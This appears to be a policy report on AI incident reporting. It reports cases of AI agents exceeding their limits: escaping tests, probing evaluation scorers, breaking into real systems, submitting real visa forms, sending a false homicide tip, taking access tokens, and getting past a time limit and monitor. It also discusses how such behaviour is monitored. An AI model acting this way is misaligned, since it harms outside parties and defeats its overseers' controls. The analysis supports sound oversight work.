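The lessons came out because OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, published reports on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. This finding is useful to other developers, who might otherwise have secured their answer keys but overlooked the scorer.

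GovAI says that such investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. OpenAI could also have refused an investigation.

### What companies publish themselves

After the Hugging Face attack, developers began disclosing many more cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. They describe agents that took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. He puts the real number of incidents at more than 80, based on his own tally of company reports and other documented cases. His company sells security, so he has some interest in a high number.

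Rivals can learn a lot from published accounts. In several of Anthropic's cases, for example, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, even though the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Any developer that hires outside evaluators can check for the same mistake.

According to the TechRadar article, about half of the incidents reached an outside party, which could have disclosed them before the developer did. In the other half, developers published cases that only their own staff knew about, but nobody outside can tell what share of such cases they publish.

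The accounts also arrive late. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the company did not notice for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. A deadline like California's would not have helped in Philadelphia, even if the law had covered the case, because nearly all the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so it probably reported within 15 days of discovery.

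### What Washington demands

The heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September, the federal government's first response to these incidents. They promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and companies do not have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

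Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI.) In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the Force issued a much sterner statement. It said that notifying the government and repairing the harm was a critical national security obligation and not optional, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The Force's leaders added that late notification "will not be tolerated".

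This probably did not create a legal duty. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). According to MeriTalk, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, and two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration. A developer that stayed silent would be taking a political risk, and perhaps a legal one under older laws, but it had no definition of what it had to report.

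Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the Force's vice chairs, is responsible for building the reporting system. It is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The Force has 120 days, ending in February 2027, to settle its recommendations.

Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said in an interview that the Force will work closely with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other enforcers (The News International, *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*). Developers are therefore in much the same position as American pilots in 1975, when the FAA, which could suspend them, asked them to report their own mistakes, except that the pilots had a promise of immunity.

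### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October, the day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a detailed summary by lawyers, gives the two central definitions:

- A *control incident* is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or ensures human oversight.
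- A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one".

An ordinary cybersecurity incident has a computer system as its target, while a control incident is one that an AI system causes, so an agent that breaks into another company's network causes both.

A control incident does not have to harm anyone. The calendar agent got past its time limit and its monitor, so this was probably a control incident, although a similar event in aviation would be called a near miss. If an engineer had seen the first booking and cancelled it before the new copy started, it would have been a control near miss. A developer that reported only near misses in the federal sense would leave out most of the close calls other developers could learn from.

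"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to email a customer's passwords to a stranger, and obeys, the agencies treat this as an instructed action and not primarily as a control incident. They would treat it as a control incident if the agent sent the passwords because it had worked out that doing so would help it finish its task. The distinction makes sense for studying how agents go wrong, since the two cases need different fixes. According to the TechRadar article, however, it leaves a gap for the victims, and the customer's passwords are exposed in both cases.

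After a developer makes any legally required reports, NIST, the NSA and CISA invite it to share control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (formerly the AI Security Center). These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The developer should also tell anyone whose systems the agent compromised, share lessons with its evaluation and infrastructure providers, and inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

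To support good reports, the practices call for keeping model weights, logs, and records of the agent's reasoning and of actions that controls blocked, and for writing a report after each incident. All of this could help a plaintiff, and Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew and when would be just as valuable to a regulator or prosecutor. The guidance does not mention legal privilege. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to have counsel direct their investigations where appropriate, to keep whatever privilege they have. That is sensible advice for a company, but NIST may learn much less about what went wrong from an account that lawyers have shaped to withstand a lawsuit.

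The two centers are also government bodies that hold identifiable reports. CIPSEA would not protect those reports as it does SafeOCS's, because NIST and the NSA do not pledge to use them only for statistics. If a journalist asked for a developer's report, the developer would probably have to rely on the general exemption for confidential commercial information. The 2015 cybersecurity act might protect the technical details of an attack, but it is less likely to cover an account of why an agent ignored its limits.

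According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to set up a community where organisations exchange lessons about AI incidents, and to study what information they need to share. This could eventually help rivals learn from each other.

### The offer of limited liability

In November the Force turned from threats to incentives. Members recommended that government agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relayed this from an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg. The official said the agencies' existing standards might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing important information.

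Other reports describe protections for a different group, the companies that are attacked. Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force wanted regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. CNA reports that participants in a meeting on 12 November discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

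If a developer's agent broke into a bank, then on Geller's account the bank's regulator would treat the bank leniently, but the developer would gain nothing. On Bloomberg's account, the developer might also get leniency. The task force statement that Geller quotes refers to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which sounds much more like the bank than the developer. Developers should probably not count on leniency until an agency puts it in writing.

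Even the more generous version would be a weak safe harbor. The Force can only advise agencies, and agencies can limit only their own actions, so the bank's customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Twelve months is also short compared with how long a lawsuit or an investigation can last. If a developer reported in the eleventh month, the policy might end while the agency still had the report. American pilots have stronger protection because a regulation backs up the FAA's waiver policy.

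Government officials and the companies met again in December. iDNES.cz reports that the companies agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee that will check their compliance with the accord is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The Czech report does not mention any decision on incident reporting.

### Whether near misses should be compulsory

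GovAI wants mandatory regimes to cover near misses, including those that happen in training, in evaluation or when a developer uses a model internally, mainly because the current rules keep failing to reveal incidents. The public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses, better ways to tell whose agent did something, and rules on what data developers must keep. All three would have helped in July, when OpenAI took days to realise that the attackers were its own agents.

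The Frontier Model Forum thinks that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better. It worries that a broad duty to report would send regulators too many anomalies and false alarms, and that companies would interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody could compare their reports. It also fears that if telling other members about a problem could trigger a duty to tell the government, companies would "rationally limit what they share" through the Forum's own exchange. Short deadlines are also a problem, because a company that has to explain a failure before it understands it may get the explanation wrong.

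The Forum makes a good point about definitions, although one would expect it to oppose the new duties because its members would bear them. Agents may try blocked actions many times a day, and each attempt could arguably present a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident. If developers had to report every attempt, the few that mattered would be hard to find.

A narrower trigger would avoid much of this. For example, the law could require a report whenever an agent reaches a computer system outside the boundary its operator has set, even if it does no harm there. Investigators could check logs to see whether an agent had done so. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack but not the calendar agent, which stayed within its permitted tools, so cases like that would still need a voluntary channel.

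The Forum's fear that sharing will trigger reporting is also easier to address than it seems. If the duty to report depends on what the agent did, a company has to report the event whether or not it has told other members. A company that planned to break the law by not reporting might still avoid telling its rivals, since they could later testify that it knew. But an exchange that works only because members can hide reportable events from the government would be hard to defend.

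Neither compulsory nor voluntary reporting has worked especially well offshore. Operators left out many production-valve failures that the law required them to report, and the companies that volunteered records to SafeOCS supplied relatively few near misses. Aviation did much better by rewarding voluntary reports, and GovAI proposes to pilot safe harbors for early and candid reporting. That proposal seems more important than whether reporting is compulsory, because a developer can satisfy almost any reporting duty with a short, uninformative report.

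GovAI's last recommendation is that developers should be required to plan repairs, someone should check that they carry them out, and the lessons should reach the whole industry. California's annual summary will not spread lessons well if only a few incidents qualify in a year, because the state may have to remove most of the useful detail to hide which companies were involved.

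## Choosing a steward for AI incident reports

Before the lessons of AI incidents can reach the whole industry, somebody has to collect the reports. Several organisations could do this, and a few have already started or drawn up plans. The experience of other industries suggests seven tests for choosing among them:

1. The steward has no power to punish the people or firms that report to it.
2. It has no stake in the market, either as an AI developer or as a company that sells things to developers.
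3. No reporter can withdraw its funding. A fee that the law required every developer to pay would pass this test, but a voluntary subscription would not.
4. A statute keeps the reports secret, because a contract does not bind a court.
5. Its staff understand AI agents well enough to ask useful questions and notice when an account makes no sense.
6. Its systems are at least as hard to break into as its members' own.
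7. It has a duty to publish lessons, so that members cannot keep them to themselves.

A steward may find it hard to have both expert staff and no stake in the market, since so many of the experts work for developers.

### The SAFE proposal

The most detailed plan for an exchange of AI incident reports is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026. It came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had formed a week earlier and had more than 120 member organisations. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

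The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a precedent. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano likened an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and can track everything it does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

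- entered or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information;
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no authorisation.

Members would also have to report certain near misses, even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. The rule would therefore cover the Anthropic models that reached the live internet after being told they were offline.

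Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish, an AI company, describe the deadlines in the draft:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
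| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The 30-day deadline fits poorly with the promise of confidentiality. A company that told SAFE about an incident in the first week might have to tell the public within a month. It could delay for security, legal or investigative reasons, which a reluctant company could easily cite. Public reports make sense when an agent has broken into somebody else's computers, but the requirement could discourage companies from reporting near misses that nobody outside the company knows about.

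Members would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, and the permissions and credentials it used. Investigators need much of this, but members should not share the credentials, since a thief could use them immediately.

SAFE would look for control failures that occur in several incidents and recommend remedies. It might also publish tests and detection rules that other companies could run. In the invented case of the agent that restarted itself through calendar bookings, SAFE could publish a test that puts an instruction in a meeting description and checks whether the monitor detects it. An engineer could run the test without knowing which developer had the incident. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* mentions existing Microsoft software that turns incident findings into repeatable checks.

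The draft calls for independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". When the draft came out, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. No one seems to have announced since then that SAFE has begun taking reports.

### What critics say about SAFE

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina argues that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, the public body that runs ASRS and has no commercial interest in the reports. Accascina, a former United Nations official, once reported himself to ASRS after he misunderstood a controller and flew into restricted airspace.

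A steward can be outside government, like the charity that runs CHIRP, but it has to be separate from the companies that report to it. SAFE may not be, because SiliconANGLE reports that the alliance itself would analyse the incidents. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists founding partners that include SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines Lab, which develop AI models, and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks. If a security company's analyst read that a developer's monitor had a blind spot, the company could use that information to sell the developer its products.

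Accascina also worries that the lessons will stay among SAFE's members, so he wants SAFE to publish them by default, with narrow, documented and temporary exceptions. The company concerned could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but not decide alone whether to publish. He would also let public bodies such as the OECD help decide how SAFE classifies incidents, without giving them the confidential reports. He thinks these bodies have to be involved early, because the founders of the internet's naming system put off seeking international legitimacy, and the system then took roughly twenty years to gain it.

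The draft offers no immunity either. TinyFish quotes its statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and rightly warns that a plaintiff could demand the evidence that members preserve. But a plaintiff can already demand any logs a developer has. The bigger danger is that developers will keep fewer logs. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes deliberately document less because they fear lawsuits.

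The alliance expects companies to report anyway, because security teams are used to sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But joining an exchange is easier than contributing to it, as the US government found with its system for sharing cyber threats.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, argued that pilots have a reason to report their mistakes first because air traffic controllers can see them on radar. A developer, however, may be the only one who knows what its agent did. He also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

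That reply gives a developer no reason to report. Flores's argument is weaker for incidents that reach another company's computers, because the victim may disclose them. It applies fully to near misses inside a developer's own systems, which are the ones a steward most needs to hear about.

### Regulators and non-regulators in nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Where the law requires companies to report, a regulator usually receives the reports. Non-regulatory agencies mostly run schemes meant for learning, and reporters may trust these agencies more because they cannot impose penalties.

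A steward could also attract companies by letting outside parties take part in its investigations, as the NTSB does. The NTSB has no regulatory authority, and companies are more willing to cooperate with it because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

These cases support the first test, but they do not prove that a non-regulator will receive more reports, because the researchers chose the schemes deliberately and the industries differ in many other ways. C3RS shows most clearly that a trusted steward may not be enough. NASA runs both C3RS and ASRS, yet only 23 of about 800 American railroads were taking part in C3RS when government auditors counted them in 2022. That count gives a tiny freight line the same weight as a national railroad, but some railroads had also withdrawn because they thought C3RS was ineffective.

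AI developers may also be harder to recruit than airlines because their industry has hardly any unions. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes. A union can promise its members that it will object if a company misuses their reports, but most engineers at AI developers have no one to do this for them.

Wei and Heim suggest that learning and accountability may need separate schemes. Authorities in California and the EU already receive mandatory reports of serious AI incidents, and New York's will do so from January 2027. A steward for near misses could leave accountability to those authorities.

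### The case for NIST

In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists published *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST. The paper compared NIST's position to NASA's. NIST sets standards but does not enforce them, has good relations with companies, and already runs a national database of software flaws. Companies, researchers and the public could all send reports and choose to reveal their identities only to the hub's staff.

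Under the proposal, a company that let the hub share a redacted version of its report would get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports. This would discourage companies from reading reports without contributing, although a company could perhaps gain access by submitting something trivial.

By a rough estimate, the hub would cost $10–25 million a year, compared with about $3 million for each of NASA's two contracts. The $10 million figure comes from the initial funding of NIST's AI Safety Institute, and the $25 million figure from comparison with a compulsory cybersecurity programme that had a budget of $73.9 million.

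Robusto makes much the same case in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). He also helped write the FAS proposal, so the two shouldn't count as independent endorsements of NIST. In the memo, he argues that Congress should create the hub by statute, because legislation would make it more likely to last and would allow legal guarantees of confidentiality that existing AI incident databases lack. Members of Congress introduced two related bills in 2024, one for a public incident database and another for a report on how to set one up. According to Wei and Heim, the United States had not enacted any such scheme by July 2025.

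A serious flaw in the FAS proposal is that the hub's staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, although the proposal would take steps to minimise retribution against companies that reported voluntarily. A developer's lawyer would probably assume that anything reported to the hub could reach prosecutors. Congress could fix this by forbidding such sharing except for crimes, much as ASRS does.

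NIST's AI center began inviting reports in October 2026, but without the statutory secrecy recommended in both proposals. The center is also part of an administration whose task force has said it will not tolerate late notification. NIST still cannot fine anyone, but developers may trust it less than they would have in 2024.

### The case for an industry steward

The alternative is to let the developers set up and fund their own body. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test powerful models before release. He argued that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract good staff and pay for computing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. An industry body doesn't have to wait for Congress and isn't subject to freedom-of-information requests.

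In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch such a body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It does not seem to have launched by December 2026.

SAFA would operate without government oversight. The companies had originally wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese news report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the delay to opposition from Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

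SAFA would set rules for how developers report incidents, and standards for testing models and certifying auditors. The news reports do not say that it would collect the incident reports itself. SAFA might be more useful if it let a separate steward hold the reports and supplied the common definitions of incidents and near misses that developers badly need.

The companies modeled SAFA on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which can fine brokers and expel them from the business. That model would be a problem if SAFA did collect reports. SAFA's enforcement powers are still undecided, but if they resembled FINRA's, developers would be confiding in a body that could punish them and that their largest rivals had founded.

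Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He says he accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports a later decision consistent with that position: in November, Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing an international pledge on AI safety that includes common technical standards.

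Gomez's objection is much stronger against SAFA than against a scheme that only collects near misses. Sharing accounts of failures can't keep a small company out of the market the way a standard that requires expensive tests can. But small companies that could not join would keep making mistakes that their larger rivals had learned to avoid. A steward should therefore accept any developer on the same terms, charge small ones less, and publish its lessons.

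Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But Meta already shares safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, so it evidently doesn't object to all cooperation. It might report to a steward that didn't also write standards, which is another reason to keep the steward separate from SAFA.

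### How the candidates compare

The table applies the seven tests to the candidates as they stood in December 2026, or as their founders had described them. "Non-profit evaluator" means an organisation like METR.

| Candidate | Cannot punish | No market stake | Reporters cannot cut funding | Secrecy by statute | Understands AI agents | Strong security | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
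| SAFE | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Unproven | Partly |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Unproven | No |
| SAFA | Unclear | No | No | No | Probably | Unproven | Unclear |
| NIST's AI center | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Unproven | No |
| Statistical agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Partly |
| MITRE | Yes | Yes | Depends on sponsor | No | Partly | Unproven | Partly |
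| Non-profit evaluator | Yes | Mostly | Depends on donors | No | Yes | Unproven | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Probably | No |

Counting how many tests a candidate passes would be misleading because some failures are much easier to correct than others. A legislature can impose secrecy or a duty to publish, and money can buy skill and security, but no law can make Nvidia or OpenAI indifferent to what happens to its competitors. The second test should therefore count for more than most of the others.

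The Frontier Model Forum is the only candidate through which the largest developers are known to exchange warnings regularly. Its *Progress Update* lists jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols among the things members have shared, and says the exchange has helped the Forum develop best practices for the industry. This makes it a good place for warnings about attackers. But its members are the developers, who also fund it, so a developer that reported its own failures would be telling its rivals about them. The Forum could change this by giving the reports to a separate staff that no member could direct, with funding committed for several years.

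The "partly" for NIST's skill reflects complaints from industry insiders that its center lacks the expertise and money to examine frontier models properly. These complaints deserve some scepticism because some of the insiders may favour a rival body. According to 李, though, some members of the group planning SAFA wanted to add to the center's tests rather than replace them, which suggests they see some value in its work.

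**A statistical agency.** CIPSEA gives an agency like BTS the best legal protection. Its staff would know little about AI agents, but it could appoint AI researchers as its legal agents, as BTS does with oil industry experts. The harder problem is that CIPSEA allows only statistical uses, so the agency would probably need the developer's consent to publish a detailed account of a single incident. BTS covers transport, so Congress or the administration would have to give the job to another agency or widen BTS's remit.

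Besides its aviation work, **MITRE** runs an incident-sharing scheme as part of ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE says trusted contributors receive protected and anonymised data. Collaborators on the wider project include JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare, Intel and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The scheme therefore suits companies that use AI and need to know how attackers might exploit it. To serve as steward for AI incident reports, MITRE would have to recruit most of the frontier developers and learn to handle failures that no attacker caused. A federal statute protects some of its aviation data but would not cover AI reports.

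**A non-profit evaluator.** METR showed in the Hugging Face case that it could find out what agents had done and why. It does not sell AI models, but it needs developers to give it access to theirs. A developer that disliked its conclusions could refuse access next time, which would hurt an evaluator almost as much as losing a grant. METR might also become tied to SAFA, whose list of possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, although some of the people listed had not yet been approached.

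Evaluators also publish judgments about named models, so a developer might hesitate to report a near miss to people who would soon be testing its next model. METR could assign different staff to handle reports and test models, but they would still share an office and an employer.

**The UK AI Security Institute.** The institute has the same conflict, since it tests developers' models for the British government and publishes some of the results. It does well otherwise because it is not a regulator, taxpayers fund it, and it has staff who understand frontier models. It gets a "partly" for secrecy because British freedom-of-information law has exemptions for confidential material, but developers would have no protection as specific as CIPSEA's. American security officials might also object if American companies sent a foreign government details of failures that they had not reported at home.

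Australia similarly plans to separate enforcement from technical work. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a proposed regulator that would enforce the rules while the Australian AI Safety Institute supplied expertise. A government review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health website recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. But the announcement of the new rules mentioned no limits on how the government could use the reports. If the institute passed everything it learned to the regulator, the separation would matter little to companies.

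No candidate passes every test alone, but two could share the work. A statistical agency could hold the reports and appoint researchers from a non-profit evaluator as its legal agents. The researchers would supply the skill the agency lacks, and CIPSEA would bind them to confidentiality as it binds the agency's own staff. To avoid a conflict of interest, they should not evaluate the same developers' models while they have access to the reports. The agency would publish totals once enough firms had contributed, and would ask for consent before publishing an account of an individual case.

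This would be slower than the Forum's exchange and more expensive than adding reports to ATLAS. It would also need a government willing to pay for reports its own regulators could not read, as BSEE has been for offshore oil.

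## One AI incident handled by four kinds of steward

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models used real websites in ways the company had not intended. Two of them, one involving a set of government forms and the other a false tip to the police, can show how other industries' reporting schemes would handle an AI incident.

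### The two incidents

Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice form would not open, or closed by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*.

Anthropic did not name the agency, but a State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, all incomplete, so the department processed none (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*). These are probably the same case, although Anthropic has not confirmed this in its report.

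The dates are less certain. The department counted one application in May and 19 in August. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both months in 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025. According to the White House, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026. Aydogan reports that Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. The first application therefore went unnoticed for about four months or for more than a year, depending on which dates are right. The comparison below assumes the 2026 dates.

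The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was the Philadelphia police's tip form for unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

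According to the police, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told them on 7 October, a delay they called unacceptable. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* gives 8 October as the date Anthropic told them, after a technical review.

### The visa forms under each design

Suppose six developers belong to each scheme and Anthropic's staff notice the visa forms on 28 September, unless the scheme finds them sooner. The last row shows what actually happened.

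| Design | Who learns first | When rivals learn | What rivals learn | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report by an engineer | The steward's analyst, within days | November | A disguised account of how it happened | What an agent does when a test page breaks |
| Company report to a statistical agency | The agency, after the quarter ends | Spring 2027 or later | Totals, if the agency can publish them | Which kinds of failure to study first |
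| Pooled logs | Whoever runs the search, in June | June or July | A search they can run themselves | Whatever their own logs reveal |
| Rapid warning | All members, on 29 September | 29 September | Two or three sentences | Live web access during tests |
| Anthropic's publication | State Department, 8 October | 9 October | An account without the agency's name | Live web access and test design |

Any steward has to improve on the last row, because rivals got a fairly useful account only 11 days after the discovery.

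Anthropic left out some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems, and an engineer could supply some of them. She could explain by telephone why the practice page kept failing and whether the model had recognised the real site as real. She might also have reported in April, before any form went out, that practice pages were breaking during tests with live web access. But only a few people may have worked on that evaluation, so her manager could probably guess who had reported it. The steward would also need her consent to tell the State Department.

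The statistical agency would first have to decide whether to count this as one event, two or 20. It might then want to combine the visa forms with similar cases. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI has said its agents interacted in unforeseen ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. But if only these two developers had such cases, the agency would have to withhold the total. Its tables might eventually show that broken test pages precede many incidents, which would help developers set priorities. Still, this design would have done the least about the visa forms.

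With pooled logs, each developer could keep its own records and run searches written by the steward. One search might look for any form that an agent submitted outside a test's approved list of websites. Run monthly, it would have found the May application in June, and Anthropic could have prevented the 19 in August. None of the other three designs could have done this unless somebody happened to notice the first form. The same search would have found the police tip within weeks. A search for cases where a model disobeyed instructions might have missed it, because nobody had told the model not to submit forms.

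Anthropic's searches show how hard it is to know what to look for. In July it reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. That review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four cases again. The police tip emerged only in late September, apparently after the company had also started to look for milder incidents. This is a good reason to let developers suggest searches to one another.

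Logs can also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped the filters from blocking contractors' conversations and from recording what they would have blocked. A search of the filters' records would have found nothing, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

A rapid warning could have been as simple as "Agents may submit real forms when a practice page fails. Check your logs and consider cutting live web access." Some evidence suggests that such warnings work. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted the review in which Anthropic found its first three cases. Anthropic published them on 30 July, and in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) it encouraged other developers to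 conduct similar reviews.

OpenAI's disclosure was public, so a confidential channel is not strictly necessary for this. But a company may be willing to warn five rivals before it has finished investigating enough to publish an account. A new scheme should probably start with shared searches and quick warnings, then have an analyst talk to the engineers about the cases that turn up.

### How AI differs from aviation

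Reports are harder to keep anonymous among six developers than among 45 airlines. The steward could also admit the companies that build tests for developers. Mint notes that in the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, a misunderstanding involving an evaluation partner had left the models online. If a partner like this works for several developers, the same misunderstanding could happen with each of them. Anonymity may also matter less than expected, since Anthropic disclosed these incidents under its own name and withheld the names of the organisations affected. A developer would probably want more protection, though, for a near miss that no outsider could discover.

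AI incidents can also be too distinctive to disguise, such as the 20 visa applications from an AI agent, but the lesson may be much more ordinary. ITmedia reports that Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's online analysis tool, found a flawed script on the same site and used it to run the calculation on the university's server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 could not click through a local government's property map, so it took access tokens from the site's settings file and downloaded the data directly. In all three cases, the expected method failed and the model used one that nobody had approved. A steward could publish that pattern, with a test for it, and leave out the visas, the university and the map. This would work less well for the invented calendar agent, because the unusual detail is what other developers need to check.

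The State Department and the Philadelphia police also needed to know what they had received, whereas a pilot who climbs 400 feet too high rarely has to notify anyone outside aviation. The police announced the false tip while Anthropic was still planning to publish its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. So a steward can promise not to reveal an incident, but it cannot promise that the incident will stay secret. The developer should tell the victim directly and give the steward its explanation of the cause. Near misses inside a developer's own systems usually have no victim, so aviation's approach suits them better.

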